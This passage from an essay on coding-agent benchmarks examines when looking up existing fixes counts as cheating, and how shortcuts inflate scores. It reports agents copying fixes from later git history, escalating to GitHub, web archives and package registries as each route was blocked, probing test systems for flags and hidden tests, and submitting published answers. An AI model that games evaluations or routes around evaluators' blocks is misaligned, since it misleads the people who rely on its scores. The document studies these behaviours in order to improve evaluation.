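A line counts only if it matches an existing line exactly, apart from spacing. If a bug fix has ten lines and four of them, such as `return null;`, already appear elsewhere in the project, its graftability is 40%.

"The Plastic Surgery Hypothesis" found that, on average, 43% of the lines in a code change already existed in the project being changed, and 11% of changes could be built entirely from existing lines. Other projects supplied only 9% on average. CodeRAG-Bench later found that language models also gained far more from code in the same project than from code outside it.

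These figures don't show that the programmers copied anything. Barr and colleagues started with finished changes and searched existing code for the pieces, and 57% of the matches were single lines. Any Java programmer will write `return null;` without looking it up. Someone who hasn't fixed the bug yet also doesn't know which existing lines to combine, and finding out may be most of the work.

Together, the two studies support the second premise for libraries and small, familiar pieces of code. Neither shows that programmers usually solve a bug by finding somebody else's complete fix for it, as Opus 4.8 did in most of its successful runs in Cursor's study.

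### Poolside's distinction between a fix and a similar problem

Researchers at Poolside had to decide which kinds of lookup to accept after a surprising jump in one model's benchmark score. They were training the model, Laguna M.1, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when, for example, its code passes the tests. Adams and colleagues noticed that its score on SWE-bench Pro had risen by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but it hadn't improved in the same way on other benchmarks.

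The agent had been reading the fixes in the project's later history. After Poolside removed that history, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries. Adams and colleagues treat these searches as cheating because the agents were looking for the answer to their exact task. But the researchers didn't want to discourage every use of GitHub, since an agent may have a good reason to read the source code of a library the project depends on.

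One run that was harder to judge was on `path-tracing-reverse`, a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests what agents can do with a command line. Path tracing draws a realistic picture of a scene by calculating how rays of light bounce around it. The agent searched for similar problems and found smallpt, a small path-tracing program, on its author's website. Smallpt had inspired the task, but the task wasn't a direct copy of it. Adams and colleagues say that this kind of search "cannot be dismissed as cheating outright", because programmers need to be able to relate a new problem to similar ones already solved.

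The agent could have learned from smallpt how to calculate where a ray hits a sphere, or how to combine many rays into the color of one pixel. It would still have had to find out how the task differed from smallpt and adapt the method. By contrast, an agent that copies the accepted fix for a SWE-bench Pro task has no such differences to adapt to.

A program that inspired the task may contain a large part of the answer. Adams and colleagues don't report how much of smallpt the agent used or whether it passed. If a weaker model failed without smallpt but passed easily with it, finding the program was probably the hard part. Finding it could be useful work, but it would be poor evidence that the first agent knew much about path tracing.

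### When the user has forbidden a source

A user may have good reasons to rule out a source even if its code works. A company may not want an agent to paste confidential error messages into a search engine. A team rewriting a competitor's program may have to avoid the original code for legal reasons.

People who defend lookup can accept that agents should follow instructions, because this principle doesn't make lookup wrong when nobody has forbidden it. But in practice, users also need to know that the agent will follow them.

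Poolside tested adding an instruction to SWE-bench Pro tasks that told the agent not to cheat by using "online solutions or hints specific to this task", or by copying solutions from other parts of the project's history. In early tests on a version of Poolside's model that was especially likely to copy, copying decreased measurably but didn't stop. Adams and colleagues give no figures. They also say the instruction makes it fair to penalize an agent for copying, since the agent can no longer blame unclear rules.

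The wording probably allows searching for similar problems. But smallpt inspired the path-tracing task, so a strict judge might call smallpt a task-specific hint. Poolside would need a more detailed rule to settle such cases.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran a larger experiment for the company Dreadnode, using cybersecurity tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs audited. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution or reading the flag from the test system's own files. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

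One version of the instructions told models to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The strictest version listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. With that version, the measured rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, but the methods shifted from web searches toward probing the test system.

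Kouremetis also reports that the instructions increased cheating in four models. This finding is less certain, because the number of runs works out to one per model for each task and set of instructions. One more case of cheating would raise a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

A clear instruction helps a lot, but a user who needs to keep an agent away from a source should also block access to it. When the user hasn't given a rule, the agent can at least report what it did. If it writes "I copied this fix from version 4.1", the user can decide whether to keep the fix.

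### When there is no answer to find

Many programming tasks have no published solution. Epoch AI warns that results on SWE-bench Verified may not carry over to companies' private code. An agent that relies on finding the original fix would have particular trouble there, because nobody outside the company has fixed the same bug and a web search would find similar problems at best.

Some real programming tasks already have a published solution. For example, a company running an old version of Django may find a bug that Django's maintainers fixed two versions later. If the company can't upgrade yet, it may ask a programmer to backport the fix, which means copying it into the old version. An agent that ignored the official fix and invented its own would be doing this job badly.

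CAISI's objection that a real agent can't "peek ahead" therefore applies to the people who fix a bug first, whose work SWE-bench imitates, but not to people who run into the same bug later. The usefulness of lookup depends on how often someone else has already solved a user's problem, and a company could estimate that from its own past repairs.

The objection to looking up existing solutions is strongest when someone uses a score on old, public bugs to predict performance on new, private ones. It is not a reason to stop an agent from searching when the agent is working on a real bug.

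### Models as access to other people's work

Some social scientists see all language-model output as a way of using other people's writing. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print and internet search, and argues that thinking of them mainly as intelligent agents is a mistake. A chatbot that helps someone with a job application, for example, draws on letters by thousands of earlier applicants.

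Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the earlier article, applies the idea to code in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He describes models as "a new form of information retrieval". He says that when you ask a model to write a regular expression (a text pattern like the one Django used to check usernames), it is connecting you with the people who used to post on Stack Overflow.

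Defenders of lookup have a good reply to anyone who says that only code the model writes itself is original: the model learned to write loops like the one in `duration_seconds` from other people's programs. If an evaluator blocks the web, the agent can't look up human work but still draws on the human work it was trained on.

An agent that can only find existing fixes is stuck when there isn't one, while an agent that learned general methods from existing code may be able to combine them into a new fix. Farrell and colleagues accept that models can reorganize and transform the information they were trained on, but expect them to be least accurate in situations that are rare in the training data or entirely new. Even if they are right about what models are, an evaluator who wants to know how a model handles new situations would have to test it on tasks without a known answer.

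Shalizi's further claim that language models do not reason or plan is hard to reconcile with more recent results. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of DeepSWE's tasks when the benchmark was new and nobody had published the solutions. It may have learned all the techniques it used from human code, but it still had to work out how to combine them in an unfamiliar project.

### Licenses and credit

A public project's license sets the conditions for copying its code into another program. If there is no license, other people can read the code but generally have no right to reuse it in their own software.

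The MIT License allows almost any use, but copies of the code must include the copyright notice and the license text. Copyleft licenses such as the GNU General Public License are stricter, because the duty to share generally covers the whole program that contains the copied code. An agent could therefore give a company code that passes the hidden tests but that the company can't legally sell as planned.

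An agent's license duties also depend on what it takes, because copyright protects the way somebody wrote a program, not the underlying method. An agent that learns from smallpt how to follow a ray of light and then writes its own code usually takes on no license duties. If it pastes in smallpt's functions, it has to follow the license. A change like replacing `$` with `\Z` is probably too short for copyright to protect.

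Copying existing code can bring license conditions, but so can calling a library, and many companies already check the licenses of everything they use. An agent could record where it found each piece of code and leave out anything with an unsuitable license. Backporting a fix to an older version of the same project is usually simpler, because the fix and the older version normally have the same license.

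People may deserve credit even when no license requires it. Farrell and colleagues point out a conflict between the people who produce information and those who distribute it, since distributors do better if they can get it cheaply. A programmer who answers a question on Stack Overflow may build a reputation when people read the answer there, but not when a model gives the same answer without naming the programmer.

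Looking up code openly can make it easier to credit the author than reproducing the code from memory. An agent that copies a function from a web page has the page's address and can include it in a comment. If the agent copies a whole change with Git's `cherry-pick` command, Git keeps the original author's name.

Remembered code is much harder to trace to its source than code a model looks up. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi say that someone with the right access to a model and its training text can trace output back to individual sources. Ordinary users don't have that access. With the network turned off, more than half of Claude Opus 5's code matched the original project on 25 E2E-SWE tasks. A ban on lookup wouldn't have prevented a license problem there, and the transcript might not have shown where the code came from.

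### Copying a fix without understanding it

An agent can also copy a fix without noticing what other code it depends on. Suppose version 3 of a project includes `duration_seconds`, which relies on `read_timeout` to reject a number without a unit. In version 2, `read_timeout` treats such a number as minutes. An agent copies `duration_seconds` from version 3 into version 2 and runs the tests. "45s", "2h" and "1h30m" return the right values, and "soon" raises an error. But "90" returns 5400, when it should also raise an error.

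New code can contain the same kind of mistake. The loop that an agent wrote from scratch in the earlier example returned 0 for "90", and the tests missed that too. A published fix at least tends to come with an explanation and a discussion among the maintainers, which the agent can read before it changes anything.

A user can ask the agent to explain what a copied fix depends on and to test those points in the older version. This would probably have exposed the difference between the two versions of `read_timeout`. These steps take extra time, so writing new code may be quicker for a small problem.

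Even if we count looking up an existing fix as part of the job, SWE-bench Pro doesn't test how well an agent does it. The agent works on the same version of the project that the maintainers repaired, so it can copy their fix almost word for word. Backporting a fix to a much older version would better test whether the agent can judge and adapt what it finds.

### Permission, usefulness and ability

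People who disagree about looking up solutions are often answering different questions. Some ask whether the agent was allowed to do it, some whether it helped the user, and others whether passing the test shows that the agent can solve other problems.

The AI company Superconductor audited its own benchmark and describes in *Preventing agent cheating* how Composer 2.5 searched a project's pull requests, found the original solution and copied it with `cherry-pick`. When the company later tested Grok 4.5, 20 of 30 solutions showed evidence of cheating. Superconductor calls the copied code solid, but says the benchmark was no longer measuring independent problem-solving. Both judgments can be right, because a solution can be good code without showing that the model could solve the problem itself.

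In another Terminal-Bench 2.0 example from Adams and colleagues, the agent had to watch a video of someone playing Zork I, an old text adventure game, and write down the player's moves. GPT-5.4 instead searched the web for a written list of commands from the same playthrough. If it had found an accurate list, a user who only wanted the moves would have been happy, but the result would not have measured whether GPT-5.4 could get the moves from a video.

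| What the agent does | Was it allowed? | Does it help the user? | What does a pass show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the project's own `read_timeout` | Yes | Yes, and it avoids duplicate code | The agent can find and use code in a project |
| Backports a published fix at a company's request | Yes | Yes, if the fix suits the older version | The agent can find and adapt a fix |
| Copies the original solution in Superconductor's test | No, according to Superconductor | The code is good, but nobody needed it again | Very little about fixing new bugs |
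| Searches for a written list of the Zork moves | Adams and colleagues treat it as cheating | Yes, if the list is accurate | Nothing about understanding video |
| Pastes copyleft code into a company's closed-source product | Probably not | It may cause legal trouble | The agent can find code that works |

The argument for lookup is mainly about usefulness. If the code is good, the license allows it and the user hasn't objected, the agent has done what the user wanted. But its benchmark score doesn't necessarily predict how well it will do on a bug that nobody has fixed. Jain makes this distinction about Cursor's own Composer 2.5. He calls its higher score real "in the narrow sense that the harness produced it", but says the score reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes.

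Breaking a rule doesn't prove that a model lacks ability either. Opus 4.8 could probably have solved most of the tasks in Cursor's study whose solutions it looked up.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, calls the search for a hidden answer a learned shortcut, disagreeing with people who see it as a sign of intelligence. Gui tested leading models in an environment where the answer couldn't leak, and nearly all of them tried to find it anyway. They searched the project's history for the fix, inspected Git's internal data files, and looked through the rest of the machine for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code.

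Gui thinks that models learned to look up existing fixes in training environments that leaked the answers. Poolside noticed the copying when it tested a model on SWE-bench Pro during reinforcement learning, but Adams and colleagues don't report whether the training tasks also leaked answers. Gui's explanation is plausible but hard to check without the models' training records. The models may also have learned from human programmers that looking for an existing fix is sensible.

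Searching Git's stored data takes technical knowledge, so Gui's description may understate what the models did. But this knowledge helps an agent find a fix and may be of little use in writing one. The attempts were also concentrated on the hardest problems, where a model is most likely to fail without the answer. Looking for a fix at that point is sensible if one exists and the user allows the search. On a benchmark with leaked answers, the same habit would raise the score most on the tasks the model is least able to solve.

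## How a test's rules change what its score shows

People use pass rates as evidence for four different claims about a coding model:

- It delivers working code when an answer already exists.
- It solves problems when it has no answer to copy or remember.
- It finds relevant existing code.
- It leaves code that people can maintain.

These abilities don't always go together. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, did far better on DeepSWE than on FrontierCode. What a score shows depends on what the evaluator lets the agent use and what gets graded.

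| Case | Existing code the agent can use | What counts toward the score | Claim the score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The project before the fix, plus anything the model remembers | Hidden tests | Delivers working code for bugs with a public fix |
| SWE-bench Pro with lookup open | The project, its later history and the web | Hidden tests | Delivers working code when an answer exists |
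| ProgramBench and E2E-SWE | None of the original project's code | Hidden tests | Rebuilds software without looking up its code |
| LiveCodeBench and DeepSWE | No published solution, though DeepSWE supplies the project | Hidden tests | Solves problems without an answer, if the model's training ended before the tasks came out |
| CodeRAG-Bench | Documents and code from a search, or the ideal ones | Search results and hidden tests, separately | Finds relevant code, and can use it |
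| RepoReuse | The library and the agent's own earlier code | Hidden tests, reuse and duplication | Builds on existing code, which is one part of maintainability |

ProgramBench and E2E-SWE fall between two of the four claims because the agent can't look up the original code, but the model may remember some of it. RepoReuse covers only part of maintainability, because code can avoid duplication and still be hard to read.

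### From a shortcut to a misleading score

A score supports a claim about an agent's ability only if the agent needed that ability to earn the score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this condition protocol validity in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* A benchmark's protocol includes everything the agent can see and change, the feedback it gets, and how the evaluator scores its work.

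A score usually becomes misleading in three steps:

1. **Expose:** the test leaves a shortcut open, such as a readable answer file or a public solution.
2. **Exploit:** the agent uses the shortcut.
3. **Mislead:** the agent gets credit, and people read the score as evidence of the intended ability.

A shortcut doesn't affect the score if the agent ignores it. In one task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, the agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables of data. The expected results were in files on the test machine, so the agent could have returned them without combining anything. It wrote a real program and never read the files.

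A score can also mislead when the agent hasn't exploited anything. On WildClawBench, another agent benchmark, an agent read a book chapter it was supposed to summarize, then stopped without submitting anything. It received a perfect score because of a grading fault.

Shao and colleagues ask only whether the score still supports the claim. An agent can follow every rule it was given and still earn a misleading score. Luo and colleagues use a different test for violations, which normally requires evidence that the agent knowingly did something improper.

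They used a language model to search 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks for this chain of events. On 53 science runs that people had also labeled, the method caught 29 of 38 cases of copying from a source and wrongly flagged two other runs, so its counts of copied answers may be somewhat low.

The paper's two main figures are nearly equal but measure different things. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, 67.0% of the audited passing runs had a misleading score. On AutoLab, 66.7% of the tasks had an open shortcut, including the table-combining task, where the agent did the work honestly.

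The audit also found problems in five of 111 DeepSWE runs (4.5%), so tasks without a published solution can still have shortcuts. Five sets of runs had no problems, but four of these came from internal test suites that outsiders can't easily check.

### A published sorting network

Another AutoLab task asks for a sorting network, which is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any set of values in order. Each comparison looks at two positions and swaps their values if they are in the wrong order. For four values, five comparisons are enough: positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, then 2 and 3. Starting from 4, 2, 3, 1, the values change like this:

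```
start      4 2 3 1
1 and 2    2 4 3 1
3 and 4    2 4 1 3
1 and 3    1 4 2 3
2 and 4    1 3 2 4
2 and 3    1 2 3 4
```

In the AutoLab task, the agent has to search for a network that sorts 16 values with as few comparisons as possible. But the task's metadata identified an already public network with 60 comparisons, which Shao and colleagues call optimal. The agent submitted that network and received full credit, and the record of the run shows no independent search.

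The task pointed to a public answer, the agent submitted it, and the benchmark counted the submission as a successful search.

This would be an excellent result for a user who only wanted the network. The user wouldn't have to trust the agent, because a network that sorts every sequence of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 values, and a computer can quickly check all 65,536 such sequences. If 60 comparisons is the minimum, a long search could at best have found an equally short network.

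So full credit is good evidence that the agent can supply a known answer, but that ability is almost no evidence that it can discover a new one. Shao and colleagues recommend using a new or unpublished version of the problem and removing the reference answer from the task. Blocking the web might not be enough, because a model could remember a well-known network.

### Measuring the gap

When a suitable comparison exists, Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut raised the score:

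G = score with the shortcut − score without it

This is called the Mislead gap. Its value for the sorting network is unknown because nobody measured how well the agent would have done without the published answer.

We can calculate G for Cursor's coding model, Composer 2.5, from the SWE-bench Pro scores that Jain reports. It solved 74.7% of the tasks with lookup open and 54.0% with lookup closed:

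G = 0.747 − 0.540 = 0.207

The gap of almost 21 points between Composer 2.5's open score and its score without access to the fixes equals about 151 of the 731 tasks, or 28% of the open score. Chance would typically move the difference between two such runs by 2.5 points at most, so it can't explain the gap. The open score therefore greatly overstates how often Composer 2.5 would solve these tasks without access to the fixes.

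Whether those 21 points count as inflation depends on what the evaluator wanted to know. If they wanted to know how often Composer 2.5 delivers working code with web access, 74.7% is the right score, because looking up existing code is part of that task.

Wang and colleagues make the same kind of subtraction in CodeRAG-Bench and treat the result as a benefit. GPT-4o's 28.4-point gain on SWE-bench Lite isn't misleading, because they designed the experiment to measure how much the right files help. The difference can also be negative, as it was for GPT-3.5 on DS-1000.

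Even if we treat lookup as a shortcut, the drop of 0.207 may overstate its effect, because the loss of documentation and the benchmark's faulty tasks could also have contributed.

Memorization has the opposite effect. If Composer 2.5 memorized some fixes, the closed score is too high and G is too small. This may be less of a problem on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. In early 2026, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorization on Pro, and no model it tested could reproduce a complete reference solution. Those results are only weak evidence about models trained since then.

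### Where the gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 come from

Shao and colleagues report gaps between 0.447 and 1.00, but this range comes from only five cases.

| Case | Shortcut | G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the grading | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback that revealed hidden information | 0.835 |
| Causal discovery | The order of the variables gave away the answer | 0.621 |
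| Frontier Science | The agent found and copied the source paper | 0.447 |

In each of these cases, somebody had already found a shortcut and a comparison score was available, so the cases don't show how large the gap is on a typical benchmark. The researchers say they don't extrapolate from them to benchmark averages. They also built the causal-discovery case themselves to test their method. In the WildClawBench case, an empty submission deserves zero, so a perfect score necessarily gives a gap of 1.00.

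The Frontier Science figure matches the difference between the average for runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average for the remaining runs (0.403). Runs were not assigned to these groups at random, so the groups may differ in other ways too. An agent persistent enough to find the paper may also be better at the rest of the work.

Composer 2.5's gap of 0.207 is well below this range, but that doesn't mean lookup is a milder problem on SWE-bench Pro, because the gap is an average over 731 tasks and lookup didn't change the result on most of them. On a single task that an agent passes with lookup and fails without it, G is 1.

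### PaperBench and CORE-Bench

*PaperBench* and CORE-Bench both test whether agents can reproduce research, but they have opposite rules on existing code, and both rules make sense. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers and asked them to write all the code needed to reproduce the results. Agents may browse the web, but they may not use a paper's original code or anyone else's online reproduction of it. The researchers wanted to measure whether agents can build and run complex experiments from scratch, and they note that CORE-Bench already tests the use of existing research code.

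*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent the original code and data from a paper. The agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a trained model was. Writing its own version would be the wrong task, because the benchmark tests whether the agent can reproduce the original code's results.

CORE-Bench asks the same questions at three levels of access. The best agent, which used GPT-4o, had these scores:

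| What the agent receives | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The output of a successful run | 60.00% |
| The code, instructions and a file that sets up the required software | 57.78% |
| The code and instructions only | 21.48% |

Without the setup file, the GPT-4o agent had to install the right software and work out which command to run, and it scored 36 points lower. Both scores are valid, but only the lower one covers that setup work. GPT-4o is now very old, but the comparison still shows how much access to a setup file can change a score.

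Even CORE-Bench blocks one source, CodeOcean, the website its papers and code come from. During one run, an agent went to the site to find out which software it was missing and tried to create an account. The agent couldn't view the site, which needed JavaScript, but Siegel and colleagues later blocked access anyway. They describe this as a safety measure. It also protects the hardest level of the test, because CodeOcean's copies include the setup files that this level withholds.

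After each PaperBench run, a program searched the logs for forbidden web addresses, and people reviewed the matches. Starace and colleagues found 10 violations in 646 runs (1.5%) and scored those runs zero. The program could only find addresses on its list, so it could have missed a copy of the code on another site. Agents need the web to download data and software, so blocking all of it would be a poor solution. Blocking only the listed sites would still let agents reach other copies.

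Starace and colleagues thought memorization was unlikely to affect the models they tested, because the papers were recent, but they warned that it could affect later models. The papers date from 2024, so today's models may well have been trained on the original authors' code.

Neither benchmark shows that an agent can do original research. PaperBench agents have the paper, which describes the method and the results they should get. CORE-Bench uses only code that is known to work, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can recognize a study whose results can't be reproduced. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes this bias toward working code as a major limitation. Research code is often less reliable. In a 2022 challenge that Siegel and colleagues examined, only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers with code and data were fully reproducible.

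### Choosing the rules

Jain advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure, design the harness around it, and explain the setup when they report results. The first step is to write down a claim specific enough for an evaluator to decide whether to block GitHub, such as "can fix bugs that nobody has fixed before" rather than "good at coding." To test whether an agent can fix such bugs, evaluators should give it the project, its earlier history and ordinary documentation, but no later version that contains the fix.

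Tests of other claims need to give the agent different access. An agent tested on backporting fixes should have the published fix and an older version of the project to adapt the fix to. If the claim is that an agent writes maintainable code, it needs to see the existing code, and the evaluator has to grade more than whether the new code passes the hidden tests.

The evaluator should then tell the model what it may and may not use. ProgramBench's instructions allow the agent to run the original program with any input and read its documentation, but forbid it to download the project through a package manager and read the source code. They are less clear about the source code of libraries the program uses, and the judges in the handlr case disagreed on this point.

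Yang and colleagues describe a "cat-and-mouse game" in which more capable models found ways around their rules, so the evaluator should also block access to any source that would make the score meaningless.

### Checking and reporting the results

Evaluators also need to audit passing runs, because a shortcut may not show up in the score. Luo and colleagues recommend replaying the old attempt after closing a shortcut, then letting agents try the task again in case another route is still open. Evaluators must also check that an honest solution still passes. In three case studies, no new attempt on the final version reached the protected information, and the judges considered every pass legitimate. Three cases are too few to show that such repairs usually work.

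An audit of passing runs can't find correct solutions that the tests rejected, so evaluators should review some failures too. OpenAI used failed attempts to help find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

Finally, evaluators should report the open and closed scores together, with the rules for each. For Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Pro, this could look as follows:

| | Lookup open | Lookup closed |
|---|---|---|
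| Pass rate | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Web access | Yes | Package registries only |
| Later project history | Available | Removed |
| Share of passes with a looked-up fix | Not published | Not published |
| What the score supports | Delivers working code when a fix is public | Solves tasks with the main lookup routes closed, but may remember some fixes |

Results for each task would also help readers judge how much of the gap was due to chance.

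An evaluator could also run both versions of the test on new tasks with no public fix. Any drop there would come from losing documentation and other ordinary help. Suppose Composer 2.5 lost four points on those tasks. If that help is equally useful on both sets, about 17 of the 21 points it lost on SWE-bench Pro would come from losing access to the known fixes.
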